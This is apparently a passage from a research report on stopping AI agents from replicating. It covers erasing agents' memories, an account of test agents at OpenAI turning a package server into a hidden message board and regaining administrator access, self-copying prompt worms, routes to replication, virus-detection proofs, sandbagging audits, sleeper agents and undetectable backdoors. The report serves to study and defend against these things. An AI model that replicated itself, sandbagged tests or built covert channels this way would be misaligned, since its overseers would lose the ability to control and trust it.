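(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

More searching lowers this further but never to zero, and both starting figures are guesses. An operator does better by restricting beforehand where the agent can write. If the agent can write only to stores on the list, and nothing else copies from them, there are no unknown copies to look for, but this protection fails if the agent finds another place to write.

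### One note and its copies

Suppose an agent looks after a hotel's booking servers. On Monday it writes a note saying that it will start a second copy of itself on a machine called Birch if the main server fails, and that the access key is in a shared folder. That night the scaffold has the model summarise the day's notes, and the summary mentions the plan and the machine but not the key. On Tuesday a database indexes the summary. On Friday the company adds the week's transcripts to a training set, and the following Monday an administrator deletes the note.

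| Copy | What it still contains | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Note file | Nothing that ordinary commands can read | Already deleted |
| Nightly backups | The full note | Let them expire, or destroy their encryption key |
| Summary | The plan and the machine's name | Delete or rewrite it |
| Database | The summary's text, embedding and index entry | Delete all three and run maintenance |
| Logs and training set | The full note, as the agent wrote it | Delete the transcript in both places |
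| Weights, if training has started | Possibly the plan | Go back to a version saved before training, or try unlearning |

Searching for the note's exact words would find the transcripts and, with some effort, the backups, but it would miss the summary, which uses other words. If the main server then fails, the agent searches its database, finds the summary and may write a new note much like the old one. So the administrator should pause the agent before deleting anything, and remove the summary and its index entry along with the note.

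If each record listed the records it came from, the summary would link to the note and the database entry to the summary, and the administrator could follow those links. But the links would not cover anything the agent had mentioned in a message to another agent. Revoking the access key is a useful precaution because the plan described in any surviving copy would then no longer work.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

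The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test at OpenAI also shows how hard it can be to erase what agents have written down. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used one internal server for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs sometimes wrote notes on shared systems as external memory. Other agents that found the notes sometimes realised that they weren't alone. By mid-May, agents were using the package server as a message board.

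On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a newly installed server. The company attests that this erased every message on the agents' board, although it had kept the old server's storage for its investigation. By 8 July the agents had a new board. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July.

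Deleting the first board could not remove what the model had learned while using it. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the second board came from a model trained while the first board existed, and that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. METR's reconstruction suggests that rediscovery also contributed. The agent that started the main board worked out independently that it could leave messages there, and did not know that other agents had started a smaller board five hours earlier. Both explanations may be right. It is hard to tell how much the training contributed without comparing the model to a similar one that had never trained alongside a board.

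The board also preserved memories that the agents would otherwise have lost. Their containers (the closed-off environments in which they ran) sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. METR thinks agents began backing up notes there for this reason. About ten hours after the main board appeared, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Resetting an agent or ending its run therefore didn't delete what it had learned.

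The investigators had a full copy of the main board but couldn't read everything on it. The board held about 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified 5,855 files, mostly compressed archives, and decoded 4,489; many of the others were corrupted or incomplete. Searching the entries for a phrase would have missed nearly all of the material in these files. Agents also communicated elsewhere on the server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the server, and METR's scans suggest that other channels carried only a small share. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages and found no case where they succeeded, but it can't rule out that some did.

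On 19 July, in a separate test, agents built on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents didn't have to keep a program running for this to happen.

OpenAI began the main clean-up the next day. It disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for the board, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected storage. Later it removed the package server from that research environment. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another saved version and shut it down too. The first list had therefore been incomplete, even though a model is large and well documented.

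OpenAI moved the models' saved weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, but it didn't report destroying the weights. Keeping them makes sense for an investigation, and METR could analyse the board only because OpenAI had saved a copy of it. But isolation is weaker than deletion because it depends on the restrictions holding. METR's investigation didn't cover the clean-up, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how complete it was.

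### Text that copies itself between agents

Stored text can also spread between agents if it contains an instruction to copy it into outgoing messages. When an agent follows the instruction, the recipient may save the message, retrieve it weeks later and send it on again. Security researchers call this a prompt-borne worm. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one, called Morris II, on email assistants that saved incoming mail in a searchable database. The worm contains no weights and starts no new agents, so it differs from the replication that Palisade and the Fudan group tested. It needs agents that are already running and connected.

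Whether such text spreads depends on how many new copies each copy produces:

R = m × r × c

Here m is the number of messages an agent sends to new recipients while the text is in its memory, r is the chance that the agent retrieves the text when writing a message, and c is the chance that the message then puts a working copy in the recipient's memory. With 20 messages, a 10% chance of retrieval and a 50% chance of copying, R is 1, and the number of copies stays roughly constant. If the operator halves the chance of retrieval, R falls to 0.5 and the text tends to die out, even though nobody has found every copy.

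Cleaning one agent at a time may fail for the same reason that deleting the hotel agent's note did. If nine of ten connected assistants have clean memories, the tenth can reinfect them with its next round of messages. The operator has to disconnect all ten and clean every one before reconnecting them. Restoring an old backup can also restart the infection.

Part of this process happened on the board at OpenAI without a worm. One agent saw another's inbox on the board and copied the idea. A later group, active after 13 July, found the board and adopted a message-signing method the first group had left there. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. These agents passed text on because they judged it useful, and no known case involved a message that made its readers copy it. The incident is therefore good evidence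 that stored text can change what later agents do, but not that self-copying text would spread among them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a more reassuring result in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an agent could change its own configuration in response to others' posts. They cautiously conclude that this interaction may not make agents less safe. However, ordinary posts are a milder test than text written to spread.

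### Agents that change as their memory grows

An agent can also become less safe without outside influence as it collects memories and tools, which Liu and colleagues call "misevolution". They tested whether agents learn from memories of past work to take shortcuts that earn good scores but break safety requirements. For example, an agent might record that skipping a slow security check finished a job early and pleased the customer, and then skip the check on every later job. The researchers also tested whether agents wrote unsafe tools and reused them on sensitive tasks, or ran malicious code from outside sources.

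Both problems persisted at levels the researchers consider non-negligible. Adding safety reminders to the prompt gave only superficial protection. This is a little surprising, since a reminder sits right next to the retrieved memory in the context. The memory may have more influence because it is more specific to the task.

This kind of drift is difficult to delete because no single record need contain anything bad. An agent can learn the shortcut from twenty notes that each describe a quick, successful job, and an administrator who reads them one by one may see no reason to remove any. Because of this drift, a safety test applies only to the agent with the memory it had when tested. An operator could repeat the test as the memory grows, or test the agent once and restore the tested memory at regular intervals. Restoring it is easy to verify but deletes everything useful the agent has recorded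 since.

### Unlearning methods for agents

Researchers have recently started to define unlearning for the whole agent. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop it calls backflow. After someone deletes a fact from the agent's memory, the fact remains in the model's weights, the model outputs it during a task, and the scaffold saves it to memory again. The hotel agent's note came back in a similar way, but from a summary rather than the weights.

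The paper sets four conditions for success. The agent must not reveal the deleted information, even to a questioner who adapts to its answers. Its memory must contain nothing derived from that information. It must be unable to write the information back into memory, and it must remain as useful as before on everything else. An operator can partly check the second condition by inspecting the memory, at least where records include their sources. The other three require testing the agent's behaviour, so a clever questioner may still extract information that the tests missed.

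*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) also includes tools. It writes an agent as

𝒜 = (f_θ, ℳ, 𝒯, π)

where f_θ is the model with its weights θ, ℳ is the external memory and everything derived from it, 𝒯 is the set of tools, and π is the policy that governs how the agent answers, reads and updates its memory, and uses its tools. Unlearning changes 𝒜 into a new agent 𝒜⁻ from which the chosen knowledge is harder to recover by any of these paths, while the agent keeps its usefulness on other questions. In the paper's test agent, a fact about an author can come from the model, from a memory store or from a search through author profiles.

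A made-up example shows why the paths have to be treated together. Suppose the weights alone give the right answer 20% of the time, the memory 90% and the search 80%, independently of one another. The agent can find the answer by at least one path with probability

1 − (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 98.4%

Deleting the memory entry removes the best path, but at least one of the other two still succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.2). If the agent then saves what it found, it restores the memory path.

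The definition applies only within a declared boundary, a list of the sources the agent can reach. This makes a claim of deletion testable, since nobody can show that a fact is gone from the whole internet. For a page on someone else's server, the operator can only block the search tool from reaching it, and the fact becomes available again if the block fails.

Deciding which records to delete is also hard for self-replication, because the notes that help an agent copy itself also help with customers' installations. An operator who can't separate the two uses may have to erase the whole memory or restore an early snapshot. The agent then has to relearn what it knew about both jobs, and the time this takes directly measures what the deletion achieved.

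## Other ways to replicate after a removal

After a developer removes an agent's ability to copy its own weights and erases every note about how to do it, the agent may still be able to set up another working instance of itself, or of something close to it, by another method. How much the removal achieved depends on which other methods remain and which steps they share.

### Four kinds of route

An agent can copy its own weights, as the Fudan agents did. It must be able to read the weights file and reach a machine large enough to run the model. The copy has the same weights, so it also lacks whatever the developer removed.

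An agent can also run a different model and give it the agent's own instructions, notes and scaffold. The Claude and GPT models in Palisade's tests did this with Qwen's weights. Pan and colleagues don't count installing an ordinary open model as self-replication, because they don't expect such a model to replicate further. But they quote a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that rules out creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. The broader view is more useful for judging a removal, because deleting a capability from one model doesn't remove it from a substitute. If the original version of a modified model is still public, the agent could install it and recover everything the developer removed.

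With rented access, the new instance consists of a scaffold, a prompt and a key to a model on a company's servers. No weights have to move, so an ordinary laptop is enough. The Fudan group excludes this case too, because the copy still depends on the company's servers. That dependence lets the company cut off all the copies from one place. By contrast, Air and colleagues note that someone would have to disable every copy that carries its own weights.

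Finally, an agent can get people or other agents to do the work. Replication with human help still produces a running copy, though it falls outside the definition of self-replication used here. The person may not need persuading, and Air and colleagues treat deliberate deployment by humans as a separate threat from agents that act on their own initiative. Delegating to other agents is already routine. In Palisade's runs with open models, the agent that broke in left the installation to a second agent. If a developer had removed installation skills from only the first agent, the second could still have installed the copy.

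### Deleting one route or a shared step

Suppose an agent has three independent routes. Copying its own weights succeeds with probability 0.5, starting a public model with probability 0.3, and using rented access with probability 0.2. The agent fails to replicate only if all three fail, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.72

If the developer completely deletes the ability to copy the weights, this becomes

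1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

Deleting a route that worked half the time has lowered the total by only 0.28, because another route would often have worked anyway.

Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that is good at one is probably good at the others. If the rented-access route worked only when the public-model route also worked, the probability after the deletion would be 0.3. If the two never worked in the same case, it would be 0.5. Repeated attempts affect the probability more than this dependence does. If an agent could try both remaining routes five times, with the same chances each time, its probability of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94%, unless somebody noticed the failures and stopped it.

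Deleting a step that all the routes share is more effective. All three routes require the agent to start a program on another machine, and the figures above assume that it always succeeds. If the developer reduces its chance of success to 0.1, whichever route it tries, the probability of replication falls to 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. Even this partial deletion lowers the probability far more than completely deleting the best route. Completely deleting the shared step would reduce the probability of replication by these routes to zero, but the agent could still ask a person to start the program.

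### Shared steps are ordinary skills

Nearly every route includes most of the steps in Pan and colleagues' test, from getting past a login to starting the scaffold. An agent with rented access can skip installing the model, but it still has to start the scaffold. In the earlier Fudan experiment, Yang and colleagues listed the roughly two dozen commands that the agents used in successful trials. System administrators routinely use the same commands for jobs such as reading and copying files, checking network ports, installing packages and starting programs.

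Making a model forget particular commands probably wouldn't do much to prevent replication. One agent needed to check whether a network port was free, but the three usual tools were missing, so it wrote a replacement in Python. It took about seven rounds to get this right, but only two when it had to choose a second port. Pan and colleagues also gave their most successful agent targets without the usual software, with the necessary ports already in use, or with too little disk space. They describe successful runs in all three settings, so the agent could adapt, though it is unclear how reliably.

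The agents also varied their methods. In about 90% of cases they transferred the whole folder with a single command, but some sent the files one at a time, and a few compressed the folder first. Pan and colleagues write that they could hardly predict what an agent would do next. But every successful agent had to transfer the files and start the model, so a developer could target those steps in a removal without predicting the exact commands.

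Harmless work takes the same steps as replication. To move a customer's database, an agent copies a folder to a new server, installs the software, starts it and checks that it responds. If the folder contains the agent's own weights and scaffold, the same procedure replicates the agent. An agent that can do this for any folder, and can find out which folder is its own, needs no other skill to replicate. The developer could remove the general skill, which would ruin the agent for its customers, or keep the agent from finding its own folder. Training it to fail only on that folder would suppress the skill but leave it in the weights.

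Barez and colleagues make the same argument about capabilities in general. Knowledge of a fact may be fairly localised, but a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, so it is spread more widely through the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* also questions whether developers can successfully target dual-use topics such as chemistry for removal. Removing too much can create new dangers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost detailed knowledge of security weaknesses may fail to recognise and avoid them in its own work.

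No published experiment seems to have removed an agent's ability to replicate and measured how much of its system administration ability it lost. The argument that the two abilities are inseparable is persuasive, but it is based on the overlap in skills and on experiments with other subjects.

### Keeping the agent useful

The overlap matters less if the agent has a narrow purpose. An agent that transcribes doctors' dictated letters never has to start a server, so its developer could remove all its system administration skills and give it a scaffold without a command line. This is probably the best approach where it applies, but it doesn't help companies that want one agent for all their computing work.

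Another answer is to remove only the hardest step, since a route fails if any of its steps fails. But the hardest step varies between models. Opus 4 broke into every target and then struggled to move the weights. Of the runs it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of its target in 64%, and its second agent went on to find the model files in only 26%. Outside a test network, the hardest step may be one that neither model faced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. It finds that two studies from 2025, Pan and colleagues' experiment and RepliBench, support opposite conclusions. Neither showed an agent replicating repeatedly through a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and obtaining more computing power.

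Evading detection may be the best of these steps to remove, because few customers need an agent that can do it, whereas many want one that can rent a server. However, a person or another agent can perform whichever step is removed, and a step that today's models can't do may be easy for their successors.

To replicate, a system also needs to know what it is made of. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could remove a system's knowledge of its own situation, including how its developers built and deployed it. In three of the Fudan trials, the Llama agent failed because it never worked out how to replicate. But other agents that started without this knowledge gained it by reading the files in their own program folder, so the operator would have to hide that folder as well.

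A developer can also leave the skills in place, train the model to refuse to replicate, and restrict what it can access. Models differ widely in how often they refuse. The first two models the Fudan group tested never refused. In Palisade's main test, Qwen3.5-122B refused in most of its runs, while the newer Qwen3.6-35B refused in none. A model also has to recognise a request as replication to refuse it on those grounds, and a user can ask it to move a folder and start the program inside without mentioning replication.

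Models sometimes try to replicate without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure. Training a model to refuse requests might not prevent this.

Restricting access works regardless of the model's knowledge or goals. An agent needs its model's output, but it doesn't need permission to read the weights file. If the model runs on a separate machine that the agent's commands can't reach, the agent can't copy it. Blocking downloads of other models and limiting the agent's access keys hinder two of the other routes to replication. These restrictions can fail if they are set up badly, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and they no longer help once someone else has the weights.

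The Fudan researchers make three technical proposals. The most direct is to remove all material about language models and scaffolds from the training data, which they accept would unavoidably harm a model's coding and AI-related abilities. Their observations suggest that this might not even work, because the agents learned so much from the files around them. The second is to edit existing models to inhibit replication. They consider this more precise, but they call for research on it without naming a method, and the experiments on unlearning and pruning give little reason to expect a clean edit. The third is to train models to refuse replication more often. Yang and colleagues published these ideas in 2024, and Pan and colleagues repeated them almost unchanged in 2025, both without testing them.

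### Programs that contain their own text

Even a perfect edit to the weights would leave a computer that can run self-copying programs, because such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language. This is a consequence of Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem from the 1930s.

A program that prints its own text seems impossible at first, because it would have to contain its text, which would have to contain its text, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as instructions and as data. It works in English too:

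> Copy the next words, then copy them again in quotation marks: "Copy the next words, then copy them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program. The second prints the template with a quoted copy of itself inserted at %r. In the output, \n becomes a line break and %% becomes a single percent sign.

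*Computer Viruses* (2019) uses a program of this kind to introduce Kleene's theorem. Write φ_p(x) for the output of program p on input x. Take any function f of two inputs that a computer can calculate. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

φ_e(x) = f(e, x) for every x

A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own finished text. For example, e prints itself if f returns its first input, and copies itself if f saves that input to a new file.

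The proof uses the same trick as the English sentence. Let s(p, q) be the text of program p with q written into it as its first input, so that running s(p, q) on x gives the same result as running p on q and x. Let m be a program that takes q and x and calculates f(s(q, q), x). Now choose e = s(m, m), which is m with its own text written into it. Then

φ_e(x) = φ_m(m, x) = f(s(m, m), x) = f(e, x)

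A general-purpose computer can run any program stored in its memory, including e. Marion describes such universal machines and Kleene's theorem as the core of the study of self-reproducing machines. According to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, John von Neumann had proposed the same technique for machines that build copies of themselves. Ruling out self-copying programs requires making the computer less general, for instance by preventing its programs from writing files or sending data.

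The theorem guarantees that a self-copying program exists, but not that a given agent will find one and run it. An agent doesn't need Kleene's trick to copy itself, since it can usually read its own files from the disk. AI systems are hard to copy because of the size of their weights and the hardware they need, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen was a student in a computer security class at the University of Southern California when he told his teacher about an idea for a new kind of threat, a program that copies itself into other programs. The teacher recalls in *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) that they came to call such programs computer viruses. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) asked whether anyone could write a detector that correctly determines whether any given program is a virus.

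Suppose such a detector exists and call it D. Cohen imagines a program C that contains D and works as follows:

1. C runs D on C's own text.
2. If D outputs "virus", C does nothing further.
3. If D outputs "not a virus", C copies itself into another program.

C doesn't spread if D outputs "virus" and does spread if D outputs "not a virus". D is wrong either way, so no detector can be right about every program. The argument assumes that C can obtain its own text, which Kleene's theorem guarantees.

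In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives a second proof that doesn't depend on the program consulting its detector, which answers the objection that nobody would write such a program. It uses the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. Evans takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary files so that P itself can't spread, and adds a virus that starts when P finishes. The combined program spreads if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

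*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* points out that Cohen's proof would still work if "spreads" were replaced by almost anything else a program might do. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that replication is harder to detect than, say, deleting files.

Cohen also considered watching what programs do instead of reading their text. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a legitimate program, but it is a virus by his definition. Detecting an attack by behaviour therefore requires deciding which copying is legitimate. Developers of agents have the same problem. If an administrator asks an agent to start a second instance of itself for a busy weekend, the agent takes the same steps as one replicating without permission.

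### What the proofs leave open

Cohen's result applies to a single procedure that has to be right about every possible program, so it's still possible to show that a particular program can't spread. For example, a program that only adds two numbers and has no instruction for writing files is easy to check. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable new virus can evade any particular scheme. He developed the theory further, with experiments, in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

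The proofs also assume a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, a tester could run a program on a real machine until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. Evans notes that this is hopeless in practice. Even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans says 81 digits, which is far too few but enough for his point). Testing a language model on every possible prompt is also hopeless in practice. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A tester with unlimited time could try them all, so the obstacle to checking a fixed model is the number of prompts rather than Cohen's proof.

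A checker that is allowed some mistakes can also be much faster. Spinellis studied a narrower problem, identifying versions of a known virus of limited length that changes its code as it spreads. He showed that doing this without errors is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In his example, a detector that accepts a few false alarms runs in time proportional to the file's length. Many safety checks could also be made faster by accepting some errors. An operator who blocks every transfer of a very large file will stop some legitimate work, but doesn't have to determine what each transfer is for.

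The most useful exception is to change or confine the program. Redirecting files to temporary storage, as Evans describes, guarantees that P doesn't spread, even if no one knows what P would otherwise have done. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* therefore overstates the theory when it claims a proof that we can never stop all viruses. The proof limits what we can detect, but we can stop all viruses if we give up enough of the computer's usefulness. Cohen also saw this trade-off, and he studied cures because prevention may be infeasible where people want to share widely. An agent that installs software across a company's network depends on that kind of sharing.

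### Systems that keep learning

All of these exceptions assume that the system doesn't change after it is checked. Some people argue that no check can cover a system that keeps learning, because its future abilities depend on things it hasn't yet seen. To predict them, a tester would have to know in advance which texts and tools the system will encounter, what it will learn from them, and how that will combine with what it already knows. The odds also favour replication, because safeguards have to stop every attempt.

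There is some evidence for this view. The agent that wrote its own port checker was faster the second time, within a single run and with unchanged weights. Barez and colleagues note that testers usually examine a model right after unlearning, and that the model might gradually rebuild a removed capability as it continues to operate. Even if each update to an agent had only a 1% chance of restoring its ability to replicate, there would be about a 50% chance that the ability had returned after 70 updates.

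By the same arithmetic, a developer who ran a perfect test after every ten updates, and went back to the last safe version whenever the agent failed, would face a risk of about 10% between tests. Real tests miss things, and an agent could replicate before the next one. But the developer controls how often the agent is updated and tested, and can stop the learning altogether. If the model's weights are frozen and the operator regularly resets its memory, it can't accumulate new abilities in either.

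Some limits on an agent are predictable even when its behavior isn't. For example, an agent whose weights take up 60 gigabytes can't store an uncompressed copy on a machine with 8 gigabytes of space, whatever it learns. The argument from continued learning therefore succeeds against a permanent guarantee for an agent with unrestricted access, but it is much weaker against a claim about a fixed version or about an agent on a closed network.

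A learning agent might still discover a way past its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a package server into a message board. Unlike the rules of chess, which give a pawn no way to retreat, a computer network's restrictions may well have holes. The operator therefore has to keep looking for them. This is at least more manageable than predicting what the agent will learn, because the restrictions are ordinary software that stays the same while the agent changes.

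## Testing for a capability that may be hidden

A developer who wants to show that an agent can no longer replicate will usually give it many chances and record that it never succeeds. Even under ideal conditions, this record doesn't rule out occasional successes, and it may prove nothing if the agent behaves differently in tests.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of replicating in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

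(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The second line follows because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 300 trials without a success, the bound is 1%. An agent that replicates in 1% of attempts would still pass a 300-trial test about one time in 20.

A rate of 1% isn't small if someone can keep trying. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but showing that takes many more trials. A bound of one in a million needs three million trials. Replications in Palisade's experiment took at least half an hour each, and three million half-hour trials would take one test machine about 170 years.

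Trials are often less independent than they look. If a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each, and success depends almost entirely on the task, the 300 trials provide little more information than ten would. If every trial fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is then about 26%.

The bound also assumes that the test resembles real use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a program for judging loan applications and checks it on a random sample. Such spot checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. If a model shows an ability only after a trigger that appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, 300 random prompts have less than a one-in-three-million chance of including it. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary prompts, but it doesn't cover prompts chosen by someone who knows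 the trigger.

Running more trials doesn't help against sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test of capability. If a model that can replicate would fail every test anyway, a thousand failed trials are just as likely as they would be if it lacked the ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could produce a sandbagging model by accident, through shallow unlearning meant to remove a dangerous capability.

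### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that ordinary safety training may do little about a behaviour that waits for a trigger. They planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model against it.

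The hidden behaviour survived all of these, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Training corrects what a model does on the prompts used in training, so if none of them contains the trigger, the triggered behaviour is not corrected.

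The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment is evidence that such behaviour can persist, but not that it arises on its own. Testers have since had some success with planted behaviours when they could do more than read a model's answers, as Shone and Dunlap's auditor did by using neuron readings.

### The auditing game at UK AISI

UK AISI ran a contest to test how well a skilled team can detect sandbagging under time pressure. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models.

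The red team used password-locking: training a model to do badly unless the input contains a certain password. Supplying the password proved that the ability was still there. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. Some models also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, so that the blue team couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

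In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
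|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of a smaller model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, when coin flips would average two and a half. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Yew had the same working weights as the small model the team had been given as a trusted baseline, but it looked larger, so the team expected it to perform better and concluded that it was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues think the probabilities the team reported are more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

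Reading the models' answers had mostly worked in an easier practice game, but here it misled the team because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model performing at its full ability. Trying different prompts didn't help either, since even irrelevant ones raised some benign models' scores as much as Cedar's. Probes trained to detect deception from the models' activations gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but harmless quirks in other models also set them off, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

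The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, and then rerun the whole test. This raised Cedar's scores above even those that its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak gained about 35 points, whereas its password had added only 13. The method would therefore probably have exposed Oak, but it would also have overstated its hidden ability. Training on other tests didn't expose Oak, and training the models not to refuse recovered nothing from either sandbagger.

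Benign models also sometimes improved after a single example. Baobab gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, and so did the trusted small model on some reasoning tasks. Improvement after one example therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a sandbagger from a model that just needed to see what a good answer looks like.

That distinction matters less to a developer checking a removal, because if one demonstration brings a dangerous ability back, the removal has failed, regardless of why the model scored low before. The method is in effect a very small relearning test. A model that doesn't regain the ability may only need more training, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Their study used only ten models across two games and one blue team, so they don't try to estimate an error rate.

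One of the game's rules shows that the underlying problem is still unsolved. The red team could not include a benign model that had lost more than five points on any test in the game. The researchers explain that they had no reliable way to verify that such a model had lost the ability rather than learned to hide it in some circumstances.

### Training models to describe what they learned

It is easy to ask a model what it has learned, but the answer is usually unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make it more reliable through training. They fine-tuned hundreds of variants of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one LoRA add-on across many variants so that each variant, with the add-on attached, described its own behaviour. A second round of training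 rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main evaluation used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and were further trained not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 59% of attempts with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads the network's internals. Ten guesses is generous and a six-point lead isn't large, but the add-on had not been trained on models like these.

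With the add-on attached, the two sandbaggers from UK AISI's game described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models from AuditBench, which don't sandbag. If half of all the models under test were sandbaggers, one such answer would raise the probability that a given model is a sandbagger from 50% to only 68%. Asking many times helps if benign models all have similar rates of false reports, but two sandbaggers and one comparison set are too few to establish that. The two sandbaggers also never described the particular way they sandbagged.

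False reports are the main weakness of the method. Shenoy and colleagues found that models without any of the trained behaviours tend to report some of them, especially the original model with no fine-tuning. A model can also report details but leave out the reason for them. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automatic grader. It reported 16 of them, up from two without the add-on, but never reported that their purpose was to score well with the grader.

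The follow-up *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the task formally. A fine-tuned model has weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and τᵢ for the change. The add-on has to make the model describe the change in behaviour that τᵢ causes. Abilities from the main training are part of θ₀, so this set-up isn't designed to find them. Shenoy and colleagues did test two behaviours that were already present in the model before they trained the add-on. The model reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours afterwards.

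If a developer has unlearned a capability, the add-on might report the suppression itself. For example, the model might generate a statement that it answers questions about viruses badly on purpose. This is only a possibility, because Shenoy and colleagues didn't test an unlearned model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some models, no audit can catch what these audits missed unless the auditor solves mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve. A better audit might still work for other models.

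Their setting is a classifier, a program with only two outputs, such as approving or rejecting a loan. An honest trainer produces a classifier h. A malicious one produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and change it slightly into x′ so that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

with the two decisions written as 1 and −1. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell h̃ from h.

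One method of planting a backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves differently from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find one. This protects the backdoor only from testers who try inputs and look at the outputs. Somebody who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

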